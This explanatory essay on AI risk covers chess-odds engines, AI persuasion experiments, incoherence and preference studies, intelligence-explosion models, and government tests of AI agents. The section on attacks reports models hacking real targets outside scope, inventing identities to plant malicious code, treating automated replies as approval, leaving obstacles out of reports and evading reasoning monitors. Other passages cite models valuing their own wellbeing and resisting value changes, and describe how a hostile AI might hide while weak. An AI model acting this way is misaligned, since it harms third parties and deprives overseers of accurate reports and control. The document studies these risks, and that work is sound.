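An ordinary chess engine looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. This is sensible in an even game, but an engine that is a queen down loses to best replies whatever it plays. Its search therefore gives little preference to tricky moves over dull ones, and it tends to play passively.

Suppose a trap costs a pawn if the opponent sees it and wins a rook, worth 5, if the opponent doesn't. If a human would miss it 30 percent of the time, the trap gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. An engine that assumes perfect replies values the same move at −1 and rejects it. (The figures are only an illustration.)

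Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how the chess engine Leela beats weaker players. Someone who picks at random can't be exploited, but wins nothing extra from an opponent who always picks rock. The versions of Leela that start with fewer pieces give up some of that safety. They avoid trades even when this worsens their position, and steer the game into pawn structures that people rarely study. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish some of these moves.

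Kaufman thinks that the side with less material should also avoid even trades against other engines, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The same reasoning supports titotal's method, in which the side with more material seeks even trades.

The clearest test is *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), which compares two ways of searching for moves at queen odds against the same fixed opponent. The standard search concentrates increasingly on the opponent's best replies as it examines more positions. Joshi's version searches each of the opponent's choices for a while, then freezes the mix of replies examined so far, including the mediocre ones, and chooses moves against that mix.

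| Positions examined per move | Win rate, standard search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, examining 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the engine play worse, because it used the extra calculation to refute its own best tricks. When the search modeled the opponent more realistically, the same extra calculation raised the win rate from 58 to 82 percent. These results come from games against one fixed opponent, which is a narrow test, but Joshi reports that the Leela bots gained about 150 Elo points against humans online after adopting the method.

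In the same game with the same handicap, more thinking can make a player do worse or much better, depending on how well it understands its opponent. An AI that overestimated its human opponents might never attempt plans that would have worked.

### Do the strongest players just draw?

Two very strong chess engines that start with equal material usually draw. This looks like evidence that contests become balanced at high ability.

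The best-known figures come from the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ends with a 100-game final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* shows that draws fell from 81 in the 2018–19 final to 50 in 2023, 43 in 2025 and 36 in early 2026, even though engines did not become worse at chess.

The draw rate in these finals depends on the opening moves the organizers choose as well as on the engines' ability. The African Chess Confederation, reporting on the 2022 final, explained that engines had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Each engine takes a turn with the favored side. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose opening variations.

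*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) provides a better test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing itself, played thousands of games under the ordinary rules of chess and nine variants. Under all ten sets of rules, a larger share of games ended in draws when the program had a minute per move than when it had a second. The advantage of moving first also shrank, with White's average score in ordinary chess falling from 51.8 percent to 50.8 percent. The same thing happened in a variant where stalemate counted as a win, so the pattern doesn't depend on stalemate being a draw.

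Chess gives limited support to the idea that rival systems can balance each other. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then a player who is already close to perfect can hold off one who is closer still, because the better player's extra skill is not enough to force a win. Near the top, further improvements may stop producing rating gaps at all.

But the draw depends on an even start. In what the African Chess Confederation calls a "busted" opening, one side's advantage is so large that whichever engine plays it wins, as happened in games 97 and 98 of the 2025 final. With openings between those extremes, small differences in skill show clearly, and Stockfish won the 2026 final by 59 points to 41. A conflict over real resources is unlikely to start as evenly as a chess game.

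The draw also depends on the rules allowing one. Joshi notes that Go has no draws. Under the usual modern rules, the player who moves second receives compensation that includes half a point, so one player always wins. Two perfect Go players who swapped colors after each game would split a long match evenly, but each game would still have a loser. If a struggle happens only once, an even split over many games doesn't help the side that loses.

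### Debaters, canvassers and AI

An AI that wanted resources it didn't have might talk people into handing them over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current systems persuade, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

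The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
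| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Then 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by about 4 points. Of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

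In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, so under those limits it argued about as well as they did. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted the effect on people better than the number of accurate claims did.

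Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted people again five to ten months later. By then the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

The participants were paid to sit through the conversation, the persuaders were strangers to them, and the largest sum at stake was a pound. No one argued the other side, and the AI and the debaters spoke to different people, so they never had to answer each other. The experiments show that AI can beat experts at a real task involving human judgment, but a 13-point shift on a survey question falls far short of persuading someone to hand over control of a data center.

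### How far the analogy goes

Chess probably understates what intelligence can do. Outside chess, titotal himself expects secret information, a much wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal to favor the smarter side. A chess engine can't recruit its opponent's pieces or hide that a game has begun. One of his readers objected that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak, so people might not discover the contest until they had lost their advantage. Chess also gives little reward for speed, since a fast player still makes only one move per turn. The AI persuaders had to take turns too, but they could put more than five times as many words into each turn.

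There are equally good reasons to think chess overstates how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. The rules are fixed and the whole position is visible, so a player gets the full benefit of careful calculation. Outside chess, a brilliant plan can fail because of a fact nobody knew. Hanania's point about practice applies here too. Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025 and could lose any of them without consequences, but a system that tried to seize power and failed might not get another chance.

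The human advantage could also be far larger than an extra queen. If people caught a dangerous AI early, titotal points out, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for its electricity and servers. Unlike chess players, people could also take time to consult one another or cut off the AI's power. In the saturation model, ample resources also had a good chance of offsetting a large deficit in intelligence.

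The balance between these arguments seems to depend mostly on when people notice what the AI is doing. Until then, it can gather resources without opposition, so the handicap in the chess games is a poor guide to the one it will eventually face. Once people notice, the quantity of resources matters more, especially if they have time to think and can keep the situation simple. We can't infer from the games how large a lead in resources people would have at that point.

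titotal adds that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much smarter rogue one, if it has enough resources behind it. Kaufman's experience offers some support, because a handicap is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. He estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If that carries over, people's head start in resources would be worth considerably more with capable AI systems on their side.

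## Do AI systems become more or less inclined to cause harm as they become more capable?

If capable AI systems rarely attempted anything harmful, people could rely on them for help, even against dangerous systems. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will attempt harm more or less often as they become smarter.

Some expect smarter systems to pursue their goals more consistently. If developers get a goal slightly wrong, such a system would pursue the wrong goal skillfully and might gather resources and resist correction, because both would help it succeed. Others expect smarter systems to behave less consistently, so that their failures look more like industrial accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. That would be a disaster, but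 the AI wouldn't be hiding anything or resisting correction.

### The hot mess theory

The accident prediction goes back to a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He noticed that humans, apparently the smartest animals on the planet, have contradictory goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He suggested that smarter agents in general tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

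To test it, he recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six sorted it by coherence, which he described as how well a single, fixed set of goals explains an entity's behavior. Nobody sorted by both, and he did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities one group considered smarter tended to be those the other group considered less coherent.

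He acknowledges that this evidence is thin. The group was small, its members had similar backgrounds, and they disagreed widely about which entities were coherent. Observers may also mistake complicated plans for incoherence. He suggests that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

Even if the theory is right, the danger could grow. Sohl-Dickstein points out that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total ability grew tenfold while that share fell from 80 to 40 percent, for example, effective ability would grow fivefold. He does find the theory reassuring in one way, because an inconsistent system would make visible mistakes at every stage of its development, whereas a consistent system with a wrong goal might cooperate until its goal and people's interests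 diverged.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced the opinions with measurements. They gave an AI model the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and looked at whether it went wrong in the same way each time. Statisticians split this kind of error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no common direction.

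As an illustration, suppose three AI assistants each have to pay a $100 invoice many times over.

| What the assistant pays | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 every time | $110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| $98 or $114, equally often | $106 | 36 | 64 | 64% |
| $90 or $110, equally often | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

All three assistants have the same total error of 100. The one that always pays $110 acts as if it favored the supplier, which is how an assistant with a wrong goal would behave. The one that alternates between $90 and $110 is unreliable but favors nobody.

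The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, whose versions differ mainly in size. All were current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would react to being disconnected.

Their most consistent result is that, on every task, models made more scattered errors on the problems where they reasoned longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder problems take longer, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same science question or software bug into a shorter half and a longer half. The model did about equally well in both, but its errors were substantially more scattered in the longer half. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget made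 errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size made less difference, and its effect depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. This seems to be because bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

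They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their average endpoint approached the correct point faster than the scatter around that average shrank. If the same holds for goals in general, developers would get systems that aim at roughly the right goal before systems that pursue any goal reliably, which would be the safer order.

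Scatter is also easier to fix than bias. If the assistant that pays $98 or $114 averaged four independent attempts before paying, its variance would fall from 64 to 16 while its bias stayed the same, and its incoherence would drop to 31 percent. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from one of the OpenAI models. But many real-world actions, such as sending a bank transfer, allow only one attempt, so their results can't be averaged afterward.

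### Does this measure incoherence?

Critics objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by the word. In the software task, for example, the researchers score each attempt by which tests the repaired program passes. For a single test with a pass rate of p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, equals the pass rate p.

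| Attempts that pass the test | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

On a single test, the model that almost never fails gets the highest incoherence score. Across many tests, the link between reliability and incoherence is looser, because the score becomes an average of pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails most. By this measure, a superintelligence that got its way 999 times in 1,000 and failed once by accident would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Some randomness is also skillful, as when a poker player bluffs unpredictably.

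The comparison of short and long attempts also has a problem. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support nearly any of them, so the extra scatter in long attempts could come from the question rather than the model. Critics also pointed out that in Gemma 3, another family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions.

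A more serious problem is that most of these errors come from a lack of ability, not from inclination. A small model in the valley experiment ends up in the wrong place because it can't find the right one. When a larger model gets it right, it shows more ability, but we learn little about what it would do if it could choose badly on purpose.

Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. They now use the name "error-incoherence" and have revised their blog post to stress that it describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. One of them still defended the wider argument. He replied that a system secretly pursuing a wrong goal would fail in a consistent direction, which would show up as bias, and that measured trends are probably a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

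That reply works only if the test gives the system some reason to pursue its secret goal. A system waiting for a chance to seize power would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. So the finding about length seems solid as a correlation but is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would pursue a wrong goal coherently.

The paper also describes an important exception to its prediction. Developers sometimes train a model toward the wrong target, for instance by rewarding code that passes the tests when they wanted code that works. A more capable model should then get steadily better at hitting that target. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks were mostly free of this problem, but worry that where it exists, it would become the main source of error as other errors shrink. Even on the accident theory, a capable system could consistently pursue a goal that its developers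 chose badly.

### Larger models have steadier preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported what looks like the opposite trend. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two of these at a time, then repeated each question with the order swapped, in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the options.

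They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale of values. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a variance σ², because the model's answers wobble. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the gap in value into a probability. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84 percent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are, and the fit improved steadily with capability.

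A model's preferences can also be circular, as when it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 percent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

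Preferences can become more consistent without becoming more dangerous. Larger models gave lower values to outcomes in which they would gain power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions, and models' preference for other kinds of power didn't change with size. However, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, which is worrying if developers need to correct a model's values later.

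All of this depends on the models' stated preferences. Their choices had no consequences, and a model with no preference still had to choose. A larger model may also give steadier answers just because it interprets the descriptions more accurately. The researchers could predict preferences from the models' internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models, which makes it less likely that the preferences are noise. But the internal activity might represent what people in the training data tend to value rather than the model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

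The two papers are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues compare a model's choices across many questions with no right answer, while Hägele and colleagues look at repeated mistakes on questions that have one. A person can have firm political views and still make random slips in arithmetic. A superintelligence could likewise have stable aims and occasionally have accidents while pursuing them, in which case the accidents wouldn't be very reassuring.

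### Attacks that nobody asked for

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven AI models. It gave them live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reported that in 10 of the runs, a model targeted real people or organizations outside the exercise. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, a model invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer spotted and rejected. Earlier that month, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during another hacking test.

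AISI then looked for the same behavior in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safer method, in which other language models simulate the outside world so that nothing real can be harmed. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The exercise did not call for such an attack, but Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set.

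Misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain Astra's attacks. It still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

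The figures don't cleanly separate inclination from ability, because they count completed attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts and Astra in 97 percent, the completion rates would be almost exactly those AISI found, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. The same rates would also result if both models always succeeded and Astra tried nearly five times as often as Sol.

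The explanation is probably a mixture of more attempts and greater ability. AISI says that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity, including fake identities and misleading comments, than the older models, which suggests that it made more attempts. But its ability had also jumped. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) tested models on a simulated company network with no deliberately built way to break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, but that doesn't explain the gap between them.

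In OpenAI's tests of the same two models on realistic browsing and office work, Astra was instead significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful steps such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls. Both results could be right if Astra respects limits in ordinary work but is more willing to violate them in an exercise about breaking into systems. A single number for a system's inclination to do harm would then be misleading, because that inclination would depend on the task. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

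AISI thinks the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have inflated the result if the model attacked because it believed nothing was real, or lowered it if the model suspected a test and held back. The July attacks on real targets make it harder to dismiss Astra's behavior as a harmless response to a simulation, although different models carried them out.

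### Newer models, similar inclinations

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. These are mostly failures of inclination, since an AI doesn't need much skill to stop at a limit or admit that it skipped a step. But they don't establish a trend. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

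The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

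Meanwhile, it had become more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work. Since its inclination to cause harm was roughly unchanged, the risk depends on whether safeguards kept pace with its ability. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

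thezvi thinks even the level alignment scores are bad news, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. This seems plausible, although a model can notice a test without changing what it does. It would be more convincing with a comparison of how the model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

Anthropic's risk rating also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5. As with Mythos Preview, the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the newer model is more inclined to cause harm. The size of the increase is unclear because the ratings are words rather than probabilities.

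None of these comparisons isolates the effect of intelligence, because each new model was also trained differently, and developers had been working on the failures of the last one. The comparisons show how the inclination to cause harm changed from one product to the next, which matters in practice, but a rise or fall could be due more to a company's training choices than to the model's greater intelligence.

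### Can safety work scale too?

More capable AI could also help people find and correct bad inclinations. In AISI's simulations, language models already invent a convincing world for each test, which makes it easy to run many tests in search of rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs on average, 300 runs have about a 26 percent chance of catching it, and 3,000 runs have about a 95 percent chance. AISI says its methods could be scaled up substantially.

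More runs help only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside. If it always recognizes the test and behaves well, three million runs will find nothing. AISI also built its scenarios from past incidents, and it calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

Another approach is to change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles based on US census data, then adjusted a model's preferences to match the assembly's. The model's political bias fell, including in situations not covered in training. This was a single case study, and political bias is a much milder problem than a willingness to attack other people's computers.

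AI systems might eventually do much of the research on alignment. OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement, and the skills that help a system build stronger models should also help it make models safer. How far people could trust the results would depend on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Research can be repeated, so if the mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, people can have the system redo the work many times and compare the answers. But if the system consistently overlooks a certain kind of flaw, perhaps because it has the flaw itself, repetition won't reveal it.

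Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same data. If the models also come to miss the same problems, using another company's model to catch what the first one missed will be less effective than it appears.

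## Does a lead over rival systems widen or close as they improve?

Rival systems can restrain a dangerous one only if they are nearly as capable. In 2026 the leading AI companies have similarly capable systems, but a small lead could grow once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Whether it does depends mainly on the returns to reinvestment, or how much a system gains by working on its own improvement.

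### One equation, three kinds of lead

The simplest description of self-improvement is a growth equation:

dA/dt = A^p

A is the system's capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The exponent p measures how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. If p is 0, the system gains the same amount every month, however capable it is. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

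As an illustration, suppose a leader starts from A = 1 and a rival follows exactly the same path after a lag.

| p | Lag | Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 36 | 30.25 | 1.19 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 8,103 | 2.72 | 13,923 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
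| 2 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.09 | 11 | 91 |

The ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's depends on the leader's percentage growth during the lag. The percentage growth rate is A^p divided by A, or A^(p−1). With p = 0.5, a system that has become four times as capable grows at half its earlier percentage rate, so the ratio shrinks. With p = 1, the percentage rate is constant, so the ratio is too. With p = 2, a system that has become four times as capable grows at four times its earlier percentage rate, so the ratio grows.

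When p is 2, the formula makes the leader infinitely capable at time 1. No real system can do that, so growth must eventually slow. If both systems level off at the same capability, the rival gets there 0.1 time units after the leader and the lead disappears. A widening lead of this kind is therefore temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do to its rivals while it lasts.

With p = 0.5, the ratio shrinks while the gap grows, and which of these matters depends on what A measures. If A were like a chess rating, where only the difference in points counts, the leader would be getting safer. If it were like the number of workers on each side, the ratio would probably matter more. The result also depends on the scale. In the p = 1 case, the logarithm of A would be 10 for the leader and 9 for the rival, with the ratio falling toward 1. Most of the estimates below avoid some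 of this problem by measuring efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and measuring the lag in months avoids it entirely.

### Neutrons and fish

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It starts with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Yudkowsky calls this average k and asks what its equivalent would be for AI.

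If k is below 1, each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress slows to a stop. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and each system contributes only a small part of the progress. If k is well above 1, one system could improve itself very quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more computing power.

Yudkowsky finds the last possibility the most plausible, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified".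 The evidence is also about natural selection, and engineers may find the next improvement more or less easily than evolution did.

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that claims of an intelligence explosion need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. Even exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, since something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth like this can occur for a while and then stop. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population, which was then growing at an accelerating rate, would become infinite by 2026.

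Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend far more on research to do so because its productivity fell eighteenfold.

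The chip figures can support either side, though. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity roughly three-million-fold. If the chips had been doing the research, and research effort had grown in step with their capacity, that growth would have been far more than enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Falling productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls faster than the supply of researchers grows.

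Thorstad's best answer is that chip capacity is not the same as intelligence. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* describes how he uses this against Bostrom, arguing that fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. He seems right that a computer with a million times the capacity does not do a million times as much research. But until recently computers did almost no research by themselves, so we can learn little from their history about how much research a more capable AI would add.

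Economists have a similar dispute about growth in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that sharply falling research productivity undercuts forecasts of explosive growth. It also reports Erdil and Besiroglu's reply that growth can still accelerate if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough. Both sides agree that returns diminish, so settling the dispute requires measuring how fast.

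### Counting papers

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same.

They begin with a toy example in which one AI writes a research paper every month. After two papers, software has improved enough for the same chips to run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster and all of them finish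 within eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their r can be converted into the p of the growth equation. If R is all the research done so far, capability is R^r, and R grows in proportion to A because the AIs do all the research. Apart from a constant, this gives dA/dt = A^(2−1/r), so

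p = 2 − 1/r

The research group Epoch AI has estimated r in several areas of computing by comparing efficiency gains with growth in research effort. The table gives the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report, along with this report's conversion to p.

| Field | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
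| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition among these, because it is closest to today's leading AI. Epoch's range for it is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be below 1. They raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures don't capture new abilities and because improvements in training multiply with improvements in how people use the trained model. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because fixed hardware limits the number of experiments. That range corresponds to a p between 0 and 1.5, so a lead could shrink, hold steady or grow.

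In their worked example, the first doubling takes a month. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

We can extend their example by adding a rival that starts a month late. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as capable as the rival whether r is 0.7 or 3. With r = 0.7, the ratio falls to about 1.2 after ten months, while with r = 3 it rises to about 10 after 73 days. An r of 3 is above the range Eth and Davidson expect with fixed hardware, but a smaller value above 1 would also widen the lead, more slowly.

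*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, gives an accelerating software feedback loop roughly even odds. It argues that there is a lot of room for improvement before any plateau because, by one very rough measure, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. This gap is a good reason to think progress could go far, but it is much weaker evidence about whether each step would be faster than the last.

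### Are chips or ideas the bottleneck?

The least certain part of these estimates is how much progress depends on experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the simple model attributes all progress to thinking. If researchers also need large experiments, and better software doesn't make those much cheaper, the model overstates the case for an explosion. On the other hand, the model ignores that the supply of chips would probably keep growing.

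Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. They add that AI researchers could choose their experiments better, find bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

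These replies are plausible, but they are hard to test against history because computing power was growing throughout the period the estimates cover. As Eth and Davidson acknowledge, researchers may have been finding the easy ideas that became available at each new scale. With fixed hardware there would be no new scale, and good ideas could run out much faster.

The data on research effort are also poor. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in how good they were. A reader of Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, similarly pointed out that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. That seems fair, though a model built on guesses can still show which guess matters most, in this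 case r.

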